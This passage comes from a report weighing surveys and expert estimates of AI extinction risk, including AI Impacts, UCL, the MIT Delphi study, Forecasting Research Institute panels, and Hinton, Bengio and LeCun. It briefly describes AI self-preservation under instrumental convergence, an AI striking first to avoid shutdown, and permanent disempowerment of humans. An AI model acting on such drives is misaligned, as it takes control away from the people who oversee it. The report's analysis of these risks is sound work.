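*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a rough idea of how people drawn by the topic would answer. Researchers put an adapted version of the first extinction question to the audience of an event at Harvard University, and the median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 per cent. The comparison is loose, because the audience differed from the AI Impacts respondents in other ways and answered more than two years later. Even so, the AI Impacts figure of 5 per cent is probably far lower than a group who took part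 because they were worried would give.

The AI Impacts team also looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, had ignored the invitation and told Scientific American that such surveys probably attract junior people, who get less email. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were indeed only 69 per cent as likely to reply as the average invitee, but they gave much the same answers. Among them, 59 per cent put at least a 5 per cent chance on extremely bad outcomes, against 57.8 per cent of all respondents. People in Asia also replied less often than average. Respondents who had studied there gave a higher median chance of extinction or disempowerment, 10 per cent, so correcting for the lower response rate in Asia would make the results more alarming.

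Mitchell's other objection is harder to answer. AI Impacts did not invite people from the main conferences on AI ethics, and reminders and payments can't correct for leaving them out. Researchers who study the present harms of AI were among the sharpest critics of the extinction statement, so including more of them might have lowered the figures. When AI Impacts widened the survey from two venues to six in 2023, researchers from the four new venues answered much like the rest, but none of those venues specialised in ethics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also raises the possibility that such surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. These researchers might expect powerful AI too soon without expecting it to be more dangerous.

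### Funders and the choice of questions

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the survey. Scientific American describes Open Philanthropy as a promoter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with available resources and increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the critic of PauseAI and Stop AI, told the magazine that more and more people were reconsidering whether the movement should set the agenda for AI.

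Grace answers that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the money went to paying respondents, which was meant to reduce bias. Grace also points to having written one of the better-known lists of arguments against AI causing extinction. The team registered its analysis plan in advance and published the anonymised answers, so sceptics can check the calculations. Funders are more likely to have influenced which subjects the team thought worth asking about than how it analysed the answers.

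Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and objected that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts. This is a fair complaint about the question on extremely bad outcomes, but the three extinction questions don't include that assumption, and their medians are no lower.

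Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it invited "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how extinction would happen, and that this drew attention away from more urgent problems. He is mostly right that the survey gave no mechanism, since even in the second question the only cause listed is an inability to control AI.

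The survey also covered present problems. AI Impacts asked about eleven worrying scenarios for the next thirty years. Of the respondents, 86 per cent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73 per cent thought the same of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people. Newspapers mostly led with the results on extinction instead.

### How far could the wording move the numbers?

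Most people have little practice with very small probabilities. Someone who thinks a disaster is barely possible may write "5 per cent" because it feels like a small number. Ezra Karger and colleagues found in 2023 that wording can greatly change such answers. They asked college graduates for the chance that AI would threaten humanity's existence. Some first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower by a factor of almost a million. A drop of that size would turn 5 per cent into about 1 in 20 million.

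Grace doubts that AI researchers made this mistake. A respondent who meant one in a million and wanted a whole number would have written 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents wrote 10 or 50, which are hard to read as attempts at a tiny number. Grace also knows of only one time the effect has been found. If seeing other examples of rare events lowered people's estimates, those who had thought longest about AI risk should have given the lowest figures, but they gave somewhat higher ones.

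These replies make a millionfold error unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible. People who think a lot about AI risk may do so because it already frightened them, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere, so their higher answers prove little. The 2023 survey did not include the lightning version. Putting it to a random half of AI researchers would be a cheap way to check for a smaller error. Until someone does that, the 5 per cent median deserves less trust than its stability from year to year suggests.

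### Experts on AI, but not on forecasting

AI Impacts found that wording had a large effect on forecasts of when AI will overtake people. It asked one group when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another group the same about every occupation. The combined forecast for a 50% chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. These dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close because an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. A similar gap appeared in 2016 and 2022.

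Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and that specialists have often forecast badly even in their own subjects. Dietterich doubts that most people who answer such surveys are performing "a careful risk analysis". Respondents took a median of 16 minutes to complete the whole questionnaire, which is too little time for one. Dietterich would rather see money go to research that assesses each risk and benefit in detail.

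Grace agrees that the forecasts are rough but gives two reasons for collecting them. The first is that governments have to decide whether to speed up a technology or regulate it, and either choice depends on a guess about the future, so they may as well hear the guesses of people who know the subject. The second is that the survey disproves the old claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about it. The second reason is stronger, because a survey can measure what researchers believe. The survey is much weaker evidence that the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent. A thousand people guessing about an event with no precedent may all make the same mistake, and averaging their answers would not correct it.

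### Extinction or disempowerment?

None of the four questions was about extinction alone. AI Impacts added "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to cover futures in which people survive but permanently lose effective control over their future. An example might be a world that machines run for their own purposes, with no prospect of people regaining a say. The two outcomes may be about equally worrying, but a researcher could think extinction nearly impossible and disempowerment quite likely.

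AI Impacts lists this among the survey's most serious weaknesses. Grace writes that nobody can tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that there is some evidence the share is low. Some respondents named other disasters in their written comments, and in Grace's experience AI researchers often express more concern about other problems. Grace concedes that if many respondents did not have extinction in mind, shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

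People often shorten this finding, in papers as well as on placards. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, reports the 14.4 per cent mean from the hundred-year question as a "mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years". The number and the time limit are correct, but the phrase leaves out disempowerment, which the question also covered, and the median of 5 per cent. An accurate summary is that at least half of the AI researchers who answered that question in 2023 saw at least a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, within a century.

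## Do other surveys and forecasters give the same picture?

In the summer of 2024 a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4 per cent of those who answered named existential risk, meaning human extinction or some other irreversible catastrophe. In the AI Impacts survey of autumn 2023, the median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or severe disempowerment. These results could both be accurate, because UCL asked for a person's biggest worry and AI Impacts asked for a probability. Other expert surveys also vary in what they asked and whom they asked.

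### What worries AI researchers most

The UCL team approached a much wider group than AI Impacts did. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed a random sample of 99,516 from the 165,226 people they identified as having posted AI papers to a popular online repository between January 2020 and February 2024. This larger group included scientists in other fields who use AI and social scientists who study it. The team offered no payment and analysed answers from 4,260 people, 77 per cent of whom worked at universities or research organisations.

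People cite two response rates for this survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 per cent, which counts the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. Of those, 5,318 finished it, and the team kept only the 4,260 who had also ticked the consent box, about 4 per cent of the people it invited. The lower figure is the fairer comparison with AI Impacts' 15 per cent. O'Donovan and colleagues assume that people who like answering questions about AI's effects on society were more likely to reply, but they don't know in which direction this biased the results.

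Of the respondents, 87 per cent thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9 per cent thought the risks were greater. Not all of the 87 per cent are optimists, since some thought the benefits and risks were equal. In a separate survey of the British public, 57 per cent thought the benefits outweigh or balance the risks, and 28 per cent thought the risks were greater. People who think the benefits are greater may still fear a catastrophe, as the answers of many optimists in the AI Impacts survey showed.

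The same goes for the 3.4 per cent. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will destroy civilisation, and is certain that AI is already spreading false information. If asked for one worry, this researcher may well name false information, because it is happening now. Opponents of the protesters therefore can't quote 3.4 per cent as the share of researchers who believe in the risk, though protesters have to accept that most AI researchers don't think of extinction first.

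The 3.4 per cent also depends on how the team sorted 3,718 free-text answers into about fifty categories. The team put 4.0 per cent of answers in a separate category for "alignment and control", the worry that AI systems won't follow human values or stay under human control. Many people who fear extinction fear it for that reason. An answer could go into as many as three categories, so the two groups may overlap, and together they make up between 4.0 and 7.4 per cent of the answers. At the top of that range they would rank just above the loss of jobs (7.1 per cent) and below misinformation (8.8 per cent). Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, grants in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 per cent figure "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about control or alignment.

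Some fears of mass death may have been counted under other categories. The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6 per cent, which would include the fear that terrorists will use AI to design a virus. Karanam found that few of the people who mentioned misuse described a particular case, so nobody can tell how many had mass death in mind.

O'Donovan and colleagues chose an open question partly because they dislike the AI Impacts approach. They think asking researchers for probabilities treats them as having privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. The open question brought up concerns that a survey about catastrophe would have missed. Fewer people named existential risk than named either hype (5.1 per cent) or the public misunderstanding AI (5.4 per cent). But a question that allows only one answer also hides variety, because a person with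 four serious worries has to leave out three. Neither team asked for both a top worry and a probability, which would have shown how the two relate.

### Concern without much familiarity

A smaller survey found much broader support for taking catastrophe seriously. Field (2025) emailed about 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and got 111 responses. Most of those emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and the rest included doctoral students, some LinkedIn contacts and AI safety researchers from the fellowship that paid for the work. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and 78 per cent (77 per cent in the detailed results) agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks".

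This statement is easy to agree with because it gives no probability. Most people would also agree that engineers should be concerned about bridges collapsing. In the same survey, 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated". The two figures add up to well over 100, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Field also asked when people should build AGI, which the survey defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Only 7 per cent answered "never", which is Stop AI's position, while 42 per cent chose "eventually, but not soon".

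Field's other main finding concerned instrumental convergence, a central part of the case for worrying about AI. This is the idea that a capable system with almost any goal would have reason to pursue the same few intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources, because these help with nearly everything. For example, a machine trying to cure a disease and one trying to win at chess would both fail if somebody unplugged them. If the idea is right, a machine could become dangerous even if nobody gave it a harmful goal.

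In Field's survey, 21 per cent of respondents knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 63 per cent had never heard of it or had heard only the name, and the remaining 16 per cent or so knew a little about it. The abstract's statement that only 21 per cent "had heard of" it is therefore slightly inaccurate.

The respondents who knew least about ideas such as instrumental convergence tended to worry least, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the research. The evidence for this explanation, which will appeal to protesters, is thin. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated only weakly with rejecting the claim that risks are overstated (0.23, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Field gave each respondent a short text,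 in most cases arguing that advanced technology is dangerous, and opinions barely changed. A few pages are a weak test, but they would probably have changed opinions more if ignorance were the main obstacle. Also, 51 per cent of respondents agreed that advanced AI will develop a drive for self-preservation, so many accepted a large part of instrumental convergence without knowing the term.

### Asking people who work on the danger

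The highest estimates come from people who have made AI risk their career. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25 per cent and the mean 34 per cent, with a range of 5 to 95 per cent. The question was not limited to AI, and some respondents put much more weight on disempowerment than on extinction. The respondents are well informed, but hardly anyone goes to such a summit without already believing that the danger is large, so their median shows how worried the field of AI safety is and is very little guide to the views of AI researchers in general.

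Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, sought a wider range of specialists. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, drawn from universities, companies, governments and campaigning or research groups. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025 and covered 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination and loss of privacy to AI that pursues its own goals. For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

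Assuming that governments and companies would take no extra precautions, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The highest estimates were 21.5 per cent for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, and 21.0 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks. When the experts assumed "pragmatic" precautions, both estimates fell to about 12 per cent, and no risk fell below 5 per cent.

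Those are startling numbers for a five-year period, but they depend heavily on how Saeri and colleagues defined "catastrophic". An outcome qualified if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy. A single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion. Experts gave environmental harm from AI, mostly from its use of energy and materials, a 12 per cent chance of being catastrophic even with precautions, and probably few of them were picturing human extinction. A leaflet that reported "a one in five chance of catastrophe by 2030" would mislead nearly everyone who read it, even though the number is correct.

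Adding the 24 figures together would also be a mistake, because the risks overlap. The same AI-designed weapon, for example, could count under two headings. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance that at least one catastrophe happens, and they warn that their percentages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The project's own web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is worded less carefully. Its headline is that 18 of 24 risk domains "carry" at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophe, which presents the experts' beliefs as if they were measurements.

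The way Saeri and colleagues chose their experts probably raised the estimates. Some volunteered through a public form. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. A specialist in AI-enabled weapons is likely to take them more seriously than a colleague who isn't one. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their experts have no record of accurate forecasting. The study's published estimates are also means, not medians.

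### What a standing panel forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of the panel's ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

The institute set a far higher threshold than Saeri and colleagues, defining a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of the people alive, or roughly 800 million, within five years. It then asked how likely AI was to cause such a catastrophe in each of two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks by then.

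| Chance of an AI-caused catastrophe, median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 10 per cent figure applies only if AI overtakes people within about four years, so anyone quoting it needs to include that condition. It is still a serious number. Under rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15 per cent by 2100, and attributed about two-thirds of that danger to AI. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves governments and everyone else less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting.

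The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters usually give lower estimates of AI risk than specialists do, but here they gave a higher one, 70 per cent. The public gave 35 per cent. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI introducing errors into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

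These answers help explain the alarming results of the MIT study. The panel's experts thought that if such an event happens, there is a one in four chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying 62 per cent by a quarter gives about 15 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because medians don't strictly multiply, but it is close to what the MIT experts gave for many single risks over a similar period. Both groups used a threshold of $100 billion. The MIT experts still look gloomier overall, because they gave such figures to 18 risks separately and their threshold for deaths was a million instead of 50. But the two groups are far closer than they appear from comparing 21 per cent with 0.08 per cent.

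### The tournament of 2022

The institute had already tested whether specialists and superforecasters could reach agreement through debate. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast dangers including nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for persuasive ones. Because it will take decades to learn whether forecasts about 2100 were right, the institute also asked participants to predict the other forecasters' answers and rewarded those who came closest.

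Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports these medians for AI by 2100:

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain alive | 3% | 0.38% |

About 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters answered, but writers sometimes leave out the superforecasters. Saeri and colleagues, for instance, state in their introduction that the tournament's forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 per cent. That figure came from 29 AI experts, and the superforecasters gave about an eighth of it.

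The forecasters argued partly about whether advanced AI would arrive in time and partly about how it could kill everyone. Sceptics thought the logistics were close to impossible because millions of people live in very remote places. They added that an AI system would gain little by hunting these people down, and that people would defend themselves. The more worried forecasters replied that an AI system could use many methods, including engineered diseases and attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once. They also thought it might strike first to prevent people from shutting it down.

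*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that after four months of discussion "neither side materially moved the other's views". In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. The institute asked them to work together to find questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would do most to change their minds.

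Both groups, however, gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce the various risks. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI one, so they probably felt that AI was short of money and attention in 2022. Even people who put the chance of extinction below half a per cent wanted more work on preventing it, which is more useful to a protester facing a sceptical audience than most of the probabilities.

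### How the forecasters have scored so far

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. By 2025 the institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against events, and four of those concerned how well AI would do on demanding tests. On these four, the AI experts had on average given the actual outcomes a 24.6 per cent chance, and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent. The biggest surprise was that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had put the chance of this happening by then at 8.6 per cent, and the superforecasters at 2.3 per cent.

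The superforecasters would presumably have given a higher estimate of extinction risk if they had expected faster AI progress. In a survey after the tournament, those who took part raised their median estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 per cent when the institute told them to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. But the experts' median also rose, from 2 to 6 per cent, so most of the gap remained. The two groups disagree about what advanced AI would do as well as about when it will arrive.

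Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group did better than a simple rule that recent trends will continue. The institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of the long-term risks. So neither the superforecasters' reputation, which favours the sceptics, nor the experts' better guesses about four AI tests, which favour the protesters, settles the argument.

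This record also matters for a survey that opponents of the protesters may want to quote. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published the views of 475 of its members. O'Donovan and colleagues cite its finding that 76 per cent thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. Scaling up means training larger models with more data and computing power. If AGI is a long way off, the case for an emergency halt is much weaker.

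The AAAI result is now weak support for that argument. It came shortly before the Olympiad result, when AI researchers had been underestimating what their own methods could do. Forecasters have since become better at predicting the near future. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close, though they were 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skill. Companies have also changed how they train their models, in addition to making them bigger, so AGI could arrive soon even if the AAAI members were right about scaling alone. Their answer also doesn't show that they thought AGI was impossible. In the UCL survey, 51 per cent of researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24 per cent disagreed. Someone who thinks AGI is inevitable could still expect it to require a new method.

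### Who was asked, and what

| Who answered | When | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 published AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Autumn 2023 | Chance that AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment, at any time | Median 5% |
| 3,718 authors of AI papers (O'Donovan and colleagues) | June–July 2024 | The one thing that most worries them about AI | 3.4% named existential risk |
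| 111 AI researchers, engineers and students (Field) | Published January 2025 | Whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 78% agreed |
| 475 AAAI members | Published 2025 | Whether scaling up current approaches will produce AGI | 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely |
| 59 leaders in AI safety | February 2026 | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Median 25% |
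| 272 experts on AI risk, 34 to 163 for each risk (Saeri and colleagues) | September–November 2025 | Chance that each of 24 AI risks does catastrophic harm (such as a million deaths or $100 billion) within five years | Mean of 10% or more for 18 risks |
| AI experts on a standing panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | May–June 2026 | Chance that AI kills more than 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
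| 29 AI experts in the tournament (Hadshar) | June–October 2022 | Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
| 88 superforecasters in the tournament (Hadshar) | June–October 2022 | The same | Median 0.38% |

Three of these rows give no probability of disaster, so they can't contradict the others. From the rest, we can roughly estimate how much the results depend on who was asked and how much they depend on the question.

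The tournament is the best guide to how much the answer depends on who is asked, because everyone answered the same questions at the same time. The experts' median was about six times the superforecasters' for a catastrophe and eight times for extinction. The safety leaders' median was five times that of the AI Impacts respondents, on a fairly similar question. Asking different people therefore seems to change the answer by a factor of five to ten, or by much more if the organisers pick people because they disagree, as the institute did in its follow-up.

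Changing the question can make a bigger difference. The institute's panel of experts gave a 62 per cent chance of an AI disaster by 2050 when the threshold was 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, but between 1 and 5 per cent when the threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity. The same experts gave both estimates in the same few weeks. The date also matters. The tournament's AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.35 per cent by 2030 and 12 per cent by 2100.

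Most of the difference between the highest and lowest numbers therefore comes from what the researchers asked. Two clashing figures may refer to disasters of different sizes or to different deadlines, so checking both helps show whether the experts disagree. Specialists and superforecasters do disagree about extinction. They had the same definition and deadline, and the gap remained after they spent four months reading each other's reasons.

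## What have Hinton, Bengio and other insiders said about the risk?

Geoffrey Hinton usually puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the coming decades at 10 to 20 per cent. He has also said 50-50 and more than 50 per cent, but in those cases he was either talking about a different event or setting aside his colleagues' opinions. Yoshua Bengio estimated about 20 per cent in 2023 and has since based his argument mainly on how little anyone knows. Both want governments to restrain the AI companies, but neither has called for the permanent ban on AGI that Stop AI demands.

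### Hinton's estimates by date

Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, at first declined to give a number. When CBS asked him in March 2023 how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, he laughed, said it was between "naught percent and 100 percent", and then called it "not inconceivable". The blog post *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* gives the exchange at length because news articles were repeating "not inconceivable" without its context. Hinton left Google soon afterwards so he could speak freely. That May, he told Reuters that AI "might end up being more urgent" than climate change (Fortune, 2023).

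His later answers refer to several different events.

| Date | Hinton's figure | What it was the chance of |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 10% | AI having catastrophic consequences for humanity |
| June 2024 | 50-50 | AI outsmarting humanity |
| 2024 | More than 50%, or 10% to 20% allowing for other people's views | The "existential threat" |
| December 2024 | 10% to 20% | Human extinction within thirty years |
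| April 2025 | 10% to 20% | AI taking control away from people |
| September 2026 | About 10% | AI killing everyone within ten years |
| October 2026 | 10% to 20% | AI wiping out humanity in the coming decades |

*辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, dates Hinton's first 10 per cent estimate of the risk to 2023 and reports that he raised it a year later. He may not have seen this as an increase. When BBC radio asked him in December 2024 whether he had changed his mind about his one-in-ten estimate, he answered, "Not really, 10% to 20%."

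Geoffrey Hinton's 50-50 figure is easy to mistake for a probability of extinction. In BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024), it is the chance that machines become smarter than people, and people might survive that.

Hinton's main estimate of the risk has hardly changed since 2024, but he now expects the danger sooner. He told the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026 that he used to think a catastrophe was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). The same total risk over a shorter period means a higher risk each year. Spread evenly, a 10 per cent risk is about a third of one per cent a year over thirty years, but about one per cent a year over ten.

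### His own impression and his colleagues' opinions

In 2024 Hinton said he thought the existential risk was more than 50 per cent. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes this remark without what he said next. He explained that he doesn't usually give that figure because other people think the risk is lower. Taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew, he thought 10 to 20 per cent was plausible. He added that people have a good chance of surviving.

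An invented example shows how the two figures can be consistent. Suppose Hinton would estimate 55 per cent from the evidence alone, while five colleagues he trusts as much as himself estimate 20, 15, 5, 2 and 1 per cent. The six estimates average about 16 per cent. Moving towards that average is sensible for someone who knows that equally well-informed people have studied the same evidence and are less worried.

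Hinton's considered answer is therefore 10 to 20 per cent. His estimate of more than 50 per cent is better for averaging the views of many experts, because the lower figure already includes his colleagues' opinions and would count them twice.

Hinton puts little weight on any of these numbers. Anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", he told CNN in September 2026, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. He had said the same of his own estimate of 10 to 20 per cent in April 2025, as Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* reported. He thought then that experts could agree only that the chance of a takeover was very likely between 1 and 99 per cent. On *Newsnight* he said that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, but also that it would be silly to say 1 per cent. But if nobody knows how to estimate the risk,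 it is hard to see what rules out 1 per cent, and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI below that.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained in September 2026 that Hinton's figure was "not grounded on science" and that all his predictions had been wrong. Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk. He told the Guardian that nobody would get on a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Huang is right that no scientific method produced the number, and Hinton more or less agrees. But no method shows that the risk is negligible either, and Huang has a financial interest in avoiding a slowdown, which would reduce Nvidia's chip sales. The bus comparison works even if the figure is imprecise, because a passenger would also refuse to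 board at 5 or 20 per cent. However, a passenger can wait for the next bus with little loss, whereas delaying AI could also delay new medicines, a benefit that Hinton himself often mentions.

### What Hinton wants done

Hinton signed the 2025 superintelligence statement, which calls for a conditional prohibition, but he describes ordinary AI regulation in much milder terms. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports him saying in September 2026 that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes, and that its purpose is "not to stop people developing things". He wants governments to have independent evaluators test AI models, which he compares to the US Food and Drug Administration's checks on medicines. He thought a voluntary slowdown by the companies was better than nothing but not good enough.

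These positions are compatible if the prohibition covers only superintelligence and the steering applies to everything short of it. He has also doubted that a full stop is possible. In an earlier talk reported by MIT Sloan, he said competition between companies and between countries makes development "just inevitable", although he thought countries should be able to cooperate against a threat they all share.

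By November 2026 Hinton sounded more impatient. Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, places him firmly among those who want to slow AI down quickly. He doubted Anthropic's argument that it should press on in case China gets there first. A protester can cite him in support of independent testing, a slowdown and a conditional ban on superintelligence. He is a poor authority for Stop AI's plan to destroy existing models, since he expects people to live alongside very intelligent machines and complains that too little work goes into how they might do it. In 2025 he suggested giving such machines a "maternal instinct", because a mother and baby were the only example he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one (Fortune, 2025).

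### Bengio: precaution instead of a percentage

Two months after signing the pause letter, Bengio told the Financial Times that the companies' race was becoming "a vicious circle", as Fortune (2023) reported. That year he also put the probability that AI "turns out catastrophic" at around 20 per cent. The remark, as quoted in If Anyone Builds It, includes no date or definition of catastrophe. Just before it, Bengio pleaded for somebody to convince him that he needn't worry, and said nobody had yet done so, though LeCun was already trying.

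Bengio worried that researchers were on the way to building machines at least as intelligent as people, and "had no clue" how to make them do what people want. In CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI safety*, he says that a programmer decides what an ordinary program will do in each circumstance, but a neural network learns from experience, "and then you get what you get".

By 2025 Bengio was basing his case on uncertainty. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) concedes that the likelihood of a catastrophe is very hard to establish and appeals to the precautionary principle. When a possible harm is extremely severe and nobody knows how likely it is, the principle requires people to assess the danger before taking the risk. Scientists have applied it to experiments that make viruses more dangerous. This argument is harder to attack than a percentage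 because it doesn't depend on a guess. The usual objection is that people can imagine an extreme harm from almost any new technology, so the principle needs some evidence that the harm could really happen.

That evidence consists of the extinction statement, the AI Impacts survey and the paper's own arguments about how machines acquire goals. Bengio signed the statement, so campaigners who cite Bengio, the statement and the survey as three separate authorities are counting some of the same opinions more than once.

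The paper proposes a "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions with a stated probability. People could then use the system to guard against harm from ordinary AI agents, which plan and act on their own. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm and block the action if the chance was too high. The paper does not ask people to stop building powerful AI. Bengio and colleagues also want to use the Scientist AI to help build superintelligence more safely, so they disagree strongly with anyone who thinks superintelligence should never exist. In a 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, Bengio called it absurd to race to have today's untrustworthy models design their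 successors. His critics reply that the design may be less sound in practice than on paper and could arrive too late to matter.

Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, has made the more modest request that governments hold companies liable for harm and make them publish their safety plans, according to Research Money's *AI development is like speeding in a car*. He has even said he would run the development of safe, powerful AI "like a Manhattan project" that served the whole world, according to CEOInterviews. In October 2026, he and Hinton joined about 400 scientists who want a global organisation to write rules for containing AI models with hacking skills and to keep a list of containment failures, Constantin reports.

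That same month he published a post titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, addressed to staff at the firms that build the most capable models. Hinton put the same dilemma to Kennedy, asking whether to join the company that worries most about safety and hope it wins, or just try to slow everyone down. Leaving also hurts outsiders, since much of what they know about unreleased models comes from worried people who stayed.

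### Yann LeCun's dissent

LeCun agrees with Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner, that any p(doom) is a wild guess. But he guesses that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios.

He has argued for years that language models learn mostly from text, understand little of the physical world and plan badly, so making them larger will not be enough to produce machines smarter than people. He has also argued that the desire to dominate comes from our evolution as social animals and is not part of intelligence. He expects engineers to choose machines' goals and improve the safeguards step by step, as they did with jet engines.

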